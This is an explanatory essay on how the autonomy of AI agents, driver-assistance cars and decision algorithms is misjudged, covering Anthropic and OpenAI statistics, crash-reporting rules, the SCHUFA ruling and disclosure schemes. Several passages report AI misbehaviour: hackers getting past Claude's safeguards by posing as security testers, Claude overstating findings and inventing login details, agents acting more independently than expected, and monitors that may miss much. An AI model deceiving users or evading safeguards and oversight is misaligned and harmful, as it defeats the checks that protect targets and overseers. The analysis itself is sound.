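Percentages can be as confusing as times if readers don't know what they are percentages of. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) misrepresented a 90% figure as the share of Claude's own code written by Claude, which makes it sound as if the model had largely built itself. An earlier figure was distorted more badly. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a viral claim about engineers to a report that Claude had written over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

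The 90% figure shows who wrote the code, but not who asked for it or decided how it should work. A function that Claude wrote to an engineer's detailed design counts the same as a bug that an agent found and fixed alone. If Anthropic's engineers resemble the Claude Code users in the follow-up study, they still make most of the planning decisions. Auto mode is the default inside Anthropic, so software reviews most individual actions, but the 90% figure doesn't show how carefully engineers read the finished code.

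The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much human work remains. If writing code were the whole job and Claude's 90% took no human time, the work would go ten times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the merged code by August. Much of the time must go to other work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and judging the results.

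### Claude's lead on 26% of research work

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported another Anthropic estimate, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

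In a quarter of the research Anthropic measured, Claude did most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. That is one level below full autonomy, which none of the work reached. Readers overestimate Claude's autonomy if they think it did that quarter by itself, and underestimate it if they think people did the rest without Claude, which was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

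The share was under 1% in February 2026. The change in the share may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because many tasks could have been just below the threshold for "leads".

Anthropic also published figures on who supervises its agents, and most of the routine monitoring is automated. In August, software examined over a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. These figures don't include researchers' checks on their own projects. The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the software misses much of what they do.

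Claude researched and graded its own contribution, so an outside check would be valuable. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey about the company's use of AI provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators monitor figures like the 26%.

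### The AI share of an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its instructions. They got around its safeguards by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Claude did most of the detailed work, such as searching networks for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting through stolen data.

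Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack, including whether to move from searching a network to breaking into it. A few decisions can determine who gets attacked and what gets stolen, even if they are a tiny share of the activity. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the hackers had to check its results.

People who hear that "AI carried out a cyberattack" may imagine that Claude chose the victims, and so overestimate its autonomy in setting goals. If they hear instead that "hackers used an AI tool", they may imagine a person directing every step and underestimate Claude's autonomy in carrying out those goals. The 80 to 90% figure describes the work of carrying out the goals and is almost no evidence about who set them.

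### OpenAI's figures for unaided work

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Type of task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
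| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

These rates measure autonomy better than the share of code written by AI, because they specify the kind of task and exclude human intervention. But OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to hand over tasks that agents do well, the rates would rise even if the agents had not improved.

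Some of the tasks outside the 25% may have succeeded with a little help, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarised the figure as agents failing 75% of the time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If that still held in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply an overall success rate above 70%. The true overall rate could well be lower, because OpenAI had updated its method and agents may have needed less help by then.

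OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time rather than output, and one researcher can have several agents working at once, so it doesn't show that agents did three-quarters of the research. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and OpenAI said that people still set research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to deploy a system.

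These figures all cover work that people assigned, so they can't measure how often agents go beyond their assignments. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a case in which OpenAI's agents acted more independently than the company expected.

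## How misjudged autonomy distorts regulation and oversight

Few regulators have records as detailed as those Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their own agents. Many regulators' rules depend instead on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a car needs a driver or whether a person took part in a decision. A wrong answer can put a system under the wrong rules or leave it under none.

A threshold like this is convenient because a company can usually work out which side its product falls on before selling it. But two systems on opposite sides may depend on people almost equally. Companies also have an incentive to design or describe a product so that it falls on the side with fewer duties.

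### Level 2 and Level 4 cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires about a hundred companies to report crashes in which their automation was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets different duties for Level 2 systems and for "automated driving systems" (Levels 3 to 5).

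| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | Monthly report if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

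Suppose a car drifts out of its lane, hits a parked van and needs a tow, but nobody is hurt and no airbag goes off. The company must report the crash if the car was driving at Level 4, but not if it was at Level 2, even if the driver was watching a film. Because the levels are based on the car's design rather than the driver's behaviour, a company must report more kinds of crash for a closely supervised Level 4 prototype than for a Level 2 car whose driver isn't paying attention.

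NHTSA kept these rules in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), reasoning that automated systems warrant more oversight than Level 2 systems because they do all the driving without a driver's involvement. That makes sense if Level 2 drivers supervise as they should, but many of the Autopilot users surveyed in 2021 were comfortable not watching the road.

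However, the rules treat the worst crashes almost identically. NHTSA also rejected a request to stop collecting Level 2 reports, because those reports had informed many investigations. Underestimating how much a Level 2 car does alone is therefore unlikely to hide a death from the agency. It is more likely to hide minor crashes that could have given an earlier warning.

NHTSA expects 3,704 initial crash reports a year about Level 2 cars and 5,425 about automated ones. It expects 2,615 of the reports about automated cars to concern minor crashes of a kind that Level 2 manufacturers don't have to report. The forecast for automated cars may be much too high. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives only 927 crashes reported by autonomous-vehicle companies in the previous 12 months. These counts don't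 show which technology is safer, because the reports don't include how far the cars drove.

NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, even manufacturers sometimes chose the wrong category, reporting some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Anyone who compared crash totals for the two categories would have attributed some crashes to the wrong technology.

The gap is wider in California. In its January draft of the state's new rules, California DMV (2026) describes an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". A Level 2 car needs monitoring, so it falls outside the permit system. The maker of a Level 4 passenger car must test it for 50,000 miles with a driver on board before getting a driverless permit. The maker must also report breakdowns in traffic and answer calls from emergency crews within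 30 seconds.

California regulates driverless cars more strictly than Level 2 cars, but it is more lenient when they break traffic laws. If a Level 2 car runs a red light, the police can ticket its driver, who faces a fine and eventually the loss of their licence. If a driverless car does the same, the police can send the company a "notice of noncompliance", for which the California State Assembly found no specified penalty. The state can also act against Level 2 manufacturers, as the case over Tesla's product names showed.

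### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The EU's main data-protection law, the GDPR, has a similar threshold. Article 22, as it stood in 2023, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and it requires safeguards for the person in each case. Read literally, "solely" would let a bank escape these requirements by having an employee click "refuse" after the computer had effectively decided.

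The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

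A German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. Article 22 required a decision that was based solely on automated processing and affected the person significantly. The CJEU found that the term "decision" was broad enough to include a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, and the score affected the woman significantly because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

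The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by calling its score only preparation, even though the score largely settled the outcome. The borrower might also have received no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender generally didn't know how the score was calculated.

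Of the four stages of a task, SCHUFA's software did the analysis and the bank formally made the decision. The ruling extended legal protection to the analysis because the analysis usually determined the decision, so a bank employee's final signature could no longer remove that protection.

After the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applied, and the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one. Borrowers also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which the CJEU interpreted in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case, in which a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check.

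Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60% after studying their income, the same score might be an automated decision for the first bank's customers but not for the second's.

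The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, questions the factual premise because lenders' contracts with credit agencies say not to rely on the score alone. But the contracts don't show how much lenders rely on it in practice. The refusal rate is better evidence but not conclusive, because employees could examine every file carefully and still agree with nearly every low score. The most informative files would be those of applicants who had a low score but otherwise looked good.

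### Who selects a weapon's target

Definitions of autonomous weapons also depend on a person's role. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected.

The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a drone like the Kargu-2 would count as autonomous if it could select its own targets, whichever mode its operators used. The second depends on what "selected" means. If approving the software's suggestion within seconds counts as selecting a target, a weapon under only nominal human control could be classed as semi-autonomous. Lavender, the program that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, would fit neither definition, because it named targets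 but did not attack them.

### How often reviewers change anything

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found that 20 restricted only decisions made "solely" by an algorithm. A government agency could avoid such a restriction by adding an employee who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

Green's deeper objection is that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the employee when something goes wrong, which is another example of the moral crumple zone. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

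Policymakers have not generally followed that advice. Spatola (2026) finds in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, both in the White House's policy framework and in new state laws.

In Spain's VioGén system, one of the better-documented examples, police officers question a victim of domestic violence and software rates her risk of further abuse. Officers can overrule the rating, but officials said they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports the same figure and concludes that, in effect, an algorithm decides how a woman is protected.

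A low rate of changes isn't enough to establish that. Let e be the share of ratings that are wrong, c the share of wrong ratings that officers change, and f the share of correct ratings that they change. Then

share of ratings changed = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose officers never change a correct rating, so f is zero. They would change 5% of ratings if 5% were wrong and they caught every error, or if 25% were wrong and they caught only a fifth of the errors. The acceptance rate would be 95% in both cases, even though the review would be perfect in the first and poor in the second.

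The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These deaths are a reason for concern, but they don't show how often such ratings are wrong, because they leave out the women who received the same ratings and came to no harm. The Interior Ministry says 14% of women rated at low risk reported being harmed again. Some of those ratings may still have been reasonable, since some women at low risk will be harmed.

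Human review sometimes works. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistaken recommendations of a tool that assesses reports of possible abuse. This is better evidence than an overall rate of changes because the recommendations were known to be wrong. In the Claude Code experiment described earlier, which also used known errors, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. People's ability to catch errors seems to depend on the task and what they know about it, so evidence from one workplace is a poor guide to another.

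Sometimes the rules discourage staff from changing a system's decisions. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group. If staff rarely made such changes, more training to spot errors might have made little difference.

### The costs of each error

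If lawmakers believe that a robotaxi needs no people, they have little reason to regulate the people who help it. California has had rules for driverless test cars since 2018 but added rules for remote assistants only in April 2026. Those rules accept a foreign driving licence. The California State Assembly notes that people who drive robotaxis remotely still have no limit on their working hours, although taxi drivers do. Markey could not get any company to reveal how often its assistants help, so it is hard to judge whether the new rules are strict enough.

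Over-attribution can also shield a company from responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. The argument is wrong even if no employee saw the conversation, because the airline chose to let the chatbot answer customers.

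A company can also make the opposite argument. Carmakers say the driver is fully responsible when a Level 2 car crashes, because the driver was supposed to be supervising it. Robertson thinks this is probably wrong under current American law, which can divide liability between a driver and a manufacturer. People who trust the automation are slower to take over, so a manufacturer that encouraged this trust may have contributed to the crash. Robertson recommends that courts consider the driver and the car as one system.

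The same company may benefit both when people overestimate a system's autonomy and when they underestimate it. In 2016, Tesla wrote that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Buyers could conclude that the car drove itself, while Tesla could still tell a court that the driver was in charge.

When a government agency underestimates an AI system's autonomy, the main harm is that an employee's signature replaces safeguards. An agency that believes its employees are making the decisions may not test the software for errors or give people a way to challenge it. The employee is responsible for thousands of decisions and may have too little time to examine any of them.

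### Inspection hours divided by label

A label can misdirect a regulator. In a hypothetical example, an "advisory" tool makes 10,000 recommendations. Staff independently check 500 of them and change 100, while the other 9,500 take effect without a check. An "autonomous" system also takes 10,000 actions, but staff review every one before it takes effect.

The 1% figure makes the advisory tool sound more reliable than it probably is, since staff changed 100 of the 500 recommendations they checked, or 20%. If they chose those 500 at random and were right each time, about 1,900 of the unchecked recommendations are also wrong. If the autonomous system makes mistakes equally often and its reviewers correct 90% of them, they will correct 1,800 actions and miss 200. Someone who counted only corrections would think the autonomous system was 18 times worse than the tool, although far fewer of its errors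 would take effect.

The regulator has 100 hours for inspections, and an inspector can examine ten randomly chosen cases an hour. On average, the inspector will find an error in 19% of the advisory tool's cases and 2% of the autonomous system's.

| How the regulator divides its hours | Autonomous cases examined | Advisory cases examined | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 autonomous, 20 advisory | 800 | 200 | 54 |
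| 50 each | 500 | 500 | 105 |
| 20 autonomous, 80 advisory | 200 | 800 | 156 |

A regulator that gives most of its time to the system called "autonomous" finds about a third as many errors as one that gives most of its time to the other system. This would still be the right choice if each of the "autonomous" system's errors did more than 9.5 times as much harm, because its error rate is 2% and the other system's is 19%.

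The result also depends on how good the checks are. If the autonomous system's reviewers caught only 13.6% of its errors, as the Claude Code testers did, about 17% of its actions would still be wrong, and dividing the hours equally would be reasonable. If the advisory tool's staff had picked out the 500 most suspicious recommendations, far fewer than 1,900 of the others might be wrong. A sensible regulator would first spend a few hours on each system to estimate these rates, then decide where to spend the rest.

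### Whether misjudgment explains what regulators do

Regulators can set the wrong priorities even when they understand how autonomous a system is. NHTSA knows that Level 2 cars need a driver, so its lighter reporting duties for them are a policy choice, not a misunderstanding. Politics may also have influenced the rules. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation early in the new administration that NHTSA would repeal its crash-reporting order. The agency kept the order but eased some of the duties.

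Whether a regulator can address misleading marketing also depends on its authority and on the scope of the particular proceeding. When someone raised misleading marketing of driver assistance during the 2026 review, NHTSA replied that the subject was outside that proceeding's scope. California could act against Tesla's marketing because its DMV licenses manufacturers and dealers.

Visible harm seems to explain regulators' treatment of Cruise better than any discovery about its remote staff. In August 2023, after its robotaxis blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV took away the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. News of how often remote staff helped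 the cars came out in November, after the DMV had taken the permit.

The origin of California's rules on remote assistants is less clear. The DMV published its first draft of the regulations in August 2024, so the Senate hearing in February 2026 can't have prompted them. The revelations about Cruise came early enough to have played a part. But the California State Assembly traces several of the other changes to a 2024 state law, which legislators passed after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about robotaxis. According to the California DMV, the state can now also limit where a company's cars drive, how fast, and in what weather, where before it had to either reach a voluntary agreement or take away the permit.

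Two European cases are also ambiguous. Spain announced an overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Critics had publicised both the 95% acceptance rate and the killings, and the killings alone could have prompted the overhaul. Poland stopped profiling unemployed people in 2019. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, calls that a successful human rights intervention, but that doesn't mean the profiling ended because someone discovered that job-centre staff had little say.

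SCHUFA is the clearest case in which the actual role of humans changed the legal result. The agency said that lenders made the decisions, and Hesse's data-protection authority had rejected the woman's complaint in 2020. The CJEU reached a different result, partly because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low and partly because it was concerned about a gap in legal protection. Without the finding about banks, it would have been much harder to argue that the score itself significantly affected her.

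On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner extended its reasoning to AI systems, saying that they, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for others to make (DataGuidance, *Hamburg*, 2023). An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants could therefore be making automated decisions if its managers nearly always follow the ranking, even if a manager signs every rejection letter.

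## Autonomy disclosures and whether they correct beliefs

Regulators would depend less on labels and signatures if companies published autonomy disclosures, which are statements of what a system does alone and what people do for it. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed four main approaches to disclosure, and a company can get around each of them.

| Approach | What the public learns | Who checks it | How a company could game it |
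|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on names and advertising | Sometimes only that a name is allowed, sometimes a list of the system's limits | Regulators and courts, usually after the advertising has appeared | Suggest independence with pictures or with words that nobody has restricted |
| Intervention rates | How often people stepped in, per mile or per task | Mostly the company itself | Operate in easy conditions, or count fewer events as interventions |
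| Graded levels | A number or a role for the user | The developer, unless an outside body assigns the level | Describe the design and leave out how people use it |
| Technical assessment | An assessor's findings about a vehicle or its code | A regulator or outside expert | Change the settings after the assessment |

### Laws on names and advertising

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to sell any other vehicle to the public, or if its marketing is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, even without a reserved term. The government planned to have the whole Act in force by late 2027.

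Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car fails this test even if its driver rarely steps in. A robotaxi that sends questions to remote staff could pass, because the staff don't watch it continuously. A passenger who sees the word "self-driving" could therefore infer that nobody is supervising the car, though remote staff may still help it.

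A California statute, in force since January 2023, forbids carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They must also give each buyer a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do. A software update that adds a Level 2 feature requires the same notice, but an update that only makes an existing feature more capable might not.

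In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver-assistance systems as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving", and to get approval before changing them through software updates. Weeks earlier, a Xiaomi car had been involved in a fatal crash, and its driver assistance had been on shortly before the impact.

Apart from California's notice, these rules address only over-attribution. A carmaker could obey all of them while its customers remained unaware that they may take their hands off the wheel, as were most of the GM owners surveyed in 2023–24. A list of forbidden words is also easy to evade. The "AutonoDrive" training in the AAA experiment led people to overestimate the car without making a false statement. The broader British and Californian tests could cover such material, but somebody has to bring a case, and California's dispute with Tesla took years.

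### California's disengagement reports

California has the longest public record of intervention rates. From 2014 it required companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning each time a car left autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. Companies also reported their test mileage, so anyone could calculate the miles per disengagement. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reports that the two leading companies in 2019 were Waymo, with 13,219 miles per disengagement, and Cruise, with 12,221. The figures are self-reported, but Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

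Cruise's figure came from only 68 disengagements, so chance could have changed it substantially. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9,600 to 15,700 miles per disengagement. That range includes Waymo's figure, so the slight difference between the two doesn't show that Waymo's cars needed less help.

The two companies also may not have counted the same events. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered deactivations that followed a detected failure or were required for "the safe operation of the vehicle". If a test driver took over because a cyclist wobbled, one company might report the event as a safety precaution, while another might leave it out after a simulation showed that the car would have avoided the cyclist anyway. Brad Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* points out that teams reported different things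 and that some disengagements mattered far more than others. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* also complains of "serious wiggle room".

Even one company's figures were hard to compare over time. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise went from one disengagement per 7,635 miles in the first half of 2019 to one per 20,110 in the second. That change is too large to be chance, but Cruise attributed it to both upgrades and new testing procedures, so an outsider couldn't tell how much the cars had improved.

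The average distance between disengagements also depends on the choice of roads. A car might disengage once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 2,000 miles in cities. If it drove equal distances on each, it would average about 3,600 miles per disengagement. If the company did 90% of its testing on motorways instead, the average would rise to about 10,500, even though the car had not improved.

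Companies disliked the reports. Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* quotes Waymo's complaint that the measure did not "distinguish its performance from others". The objection was sound, although companies with poor figures had an obvious reason to criticise the reports. When the California DMV released the 2025 figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it also warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

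A more basic gap was that the reports covered only testing. By September 2025 Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly, but it did not have to report any disengagements from its commercial service.

### What California requires now

California at first planned to fix the disengagement reports. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports with standard categories, and would have required companies to count a disengagement even if a later simulation suggested it had been unnecessary. Companies urged the state to count only system failures. California DMV agreed in the final version, explaining that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry group SVLG welcomed the change in a comment letter but objected to the general increase in reporting.

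The DMV's reason concerns safety, but disengagements may still be useful for judging autonomy. When a test driver takes over as a precaution, the car may have been in no danger, but a person still did part of the driving. Dropping those events may have improved the state's measure of safety while making its measure of autonomy less accurate.

The regulations adopted in April 2026 require four regular reports besides those on crashes.

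| Report | What counts | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver, or the user of a Level 3 car, takes over because of a malfunction | Tests with a driver, and Level 3 cars in public use |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests and Level 4 or 5 cars in public use |
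| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Tests only |
| Mileage | Miles driven | Tests and cars in public use |

Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on tests start on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on cars in public use are due by 30 September.

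The California DMV's regulations fix some of the old problems. Commercial fleets now have to report, and a company can't use a simulation to excuse a system failure. Test companies also have to explain each failure in enough detail for a non-technical person to understand.

However, the state will still learn about remote assistance mainly when it fails. The report on an immobilisation must list what the company tried before someone moved the car by hand, and remote assistance is one of the options. But most long stops would not count as immobilisations. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, and over 1,500 of them would not count because nobody had to retrieve the car, even if it had waited for an assistant's answer.

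San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asked for monthly figures on how quickly companies answer calls from emergency crews. The California State Assembly found that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the power cut and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call. The state now requires companies to answer within 30 seconds, but the DMV's list of regular reports does not include response times.

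### Levels and certificates for AI agents

Nobody has imposed a comparable reporting system on AI agents, but researchers have proposed ways to grade them. Feng and colleagues define five levels based on the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own agents by risk, uses the same levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

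| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and act together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when a specified risk requires approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only monitor |

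Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request, to help a user understand generative AI's effect on the American economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At Level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, and they share the work, though the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At Level 3, the user can comment on the plan and pause the agent but may have no way to take over.

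"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. Other developers and agents could use a certificate to learn how an agent behaves, and a company could check an agent's level before connecting it to its own systems. This would improve on the SAE levels of driving automation, which manufacturers assign to their own cars.

Such a certificate could still mislead people about exercised autonomy. An agent that needs approval for risky actions is at Level 4, but if its user approves everything without reading it, the user is effectively an observer. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a clearly dangerous command. Feng and colleagues suggest letting a user work with the agent during an evaluation, which would show more than a benchmark the agent completes alone, but the participants would have to be as busy and bored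 as real users.

The names of the levels may also confuse people. *Defining AI Agents* compares several scales on which "Level 2" means different things. On one, a Level 2 system can carry out a range of automated tasks. On Morris and colleagues' scale, Level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which contributes only when a person calls on it. At Level 3 of Feng's scale, the *user* is the consultant and the agent takes the lead. Someone who remembers only that an agent is at the "consultant" level could be wrong about whether the person or the agent leads.

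### Inspecting an agent's code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes assessing an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and determines when it must stop for a person. An assessor scores the code for impact and oversight without running the agent. This costs less than a live test, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment.

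"Measuring AI Agent Autonomy: Towards a Scalable Approach with Code Inspection" demonstrates its method on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. In early versions of AutoGen, one setting determined whether an agent asked for human input always, only when it was about to stop, or never. An assessor could find that setting in seconds. An agent that can only read files and always asks for input would have low impact and close oversight, while one that can delete a database and never asks would have high impact and little oversight.

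Code is better evidence than a sales page because it determines what the agent can do without asking. But you can't always tell from the code whether a person reads the agent's requests or a second program approves them all. An assessment also applies only to the version of the code that the assessor read. Most companies keep their code private, so outsiders would need access to it or an assessor they trust. The UK Act takes a similar approach to cars by requiring the government to authorise a vehicle before anyone can sell it as self-driving.

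### What developers of AI agents disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, including its level of autonomy, when it needs approval and how a user can stop it. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were most common in the entries on how agents interact with other systems and on safety and evaluation, and 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty.

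Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of the 30 agents. By default, most of the agents do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Someone who gets an email from such an agent may assume that a person wrote it, an extreme case of under-attribution.

Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they had no information about a safeguard and "none" when they had confirmed its absence, so "none found" doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Nor does a full entry prove that a safeguard works, because they relied on documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. The Index is therefore a good guide to what developers have published about an agent's design, but a poor guide to how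 much the agent does alone in use.

### Whether telling people works

Even an accurate disclosure is useful only if people understand and believe it. *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test of short labels on news stories by Steve Bien-Aimé and three colleagues. They showed 269 American adults the same Associated Press health story, each with one of five bylines. The story was by a "staff writer", by a staff writer "with AI tool", "with AI assistance" or "with AI collaboration", or "by AI". Participants then explained what they thought the byline meant.

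Readers who saw the same kind of label had very different ideas of how AI and people had divided the work. Some thought AI had written most of the story and a person had tidied it up, while others thought a person had written it and used AI to check facts or wording. Many who saw "by AI" still assumed that a human had been involved. Some who saw "staff writer" suspected that AI had written the story and that the missing name was meant to hide this. Readers who knew more about how the media work were more likely to think AI had done most of the writing.

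These results are strong evidence that the labels were vague but weaker evidence that readers were wrong. "With AI assistance" could truthfully describe either a spelling check or a full first draft, so it had no single correct interpretation. "By AI" is clearer, and readers who assumed a human editor was involved may have underestimated the AI's role as the byline described it. But their assumption was sensible, because many newsrooms do have an editor check AI-written stories.

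Drivers have done better with specific instructions. After training, nearly everyone in the AAA experiment knew that they had to keep watching the road, though fewer knew which hazards the car would miss. Singer and Jenness didn't measure participants' beliefs before the training, so nobody can calculate how much it changed them. It probably changed some, because many participants had arrived expecting the car to do more.

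Messages inside the car can describe what the system is currently doing. In 2019, IIHS tested such messages by showing 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Half first received brief training on the dashboard symbols. Most of those without training had trouble recognising when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane, and even trained participants often couldn't explain why lane-keeping had stopped. This suggests that the symbols need an explanation, although the experiment compared two groups and did not track changes in the same people.

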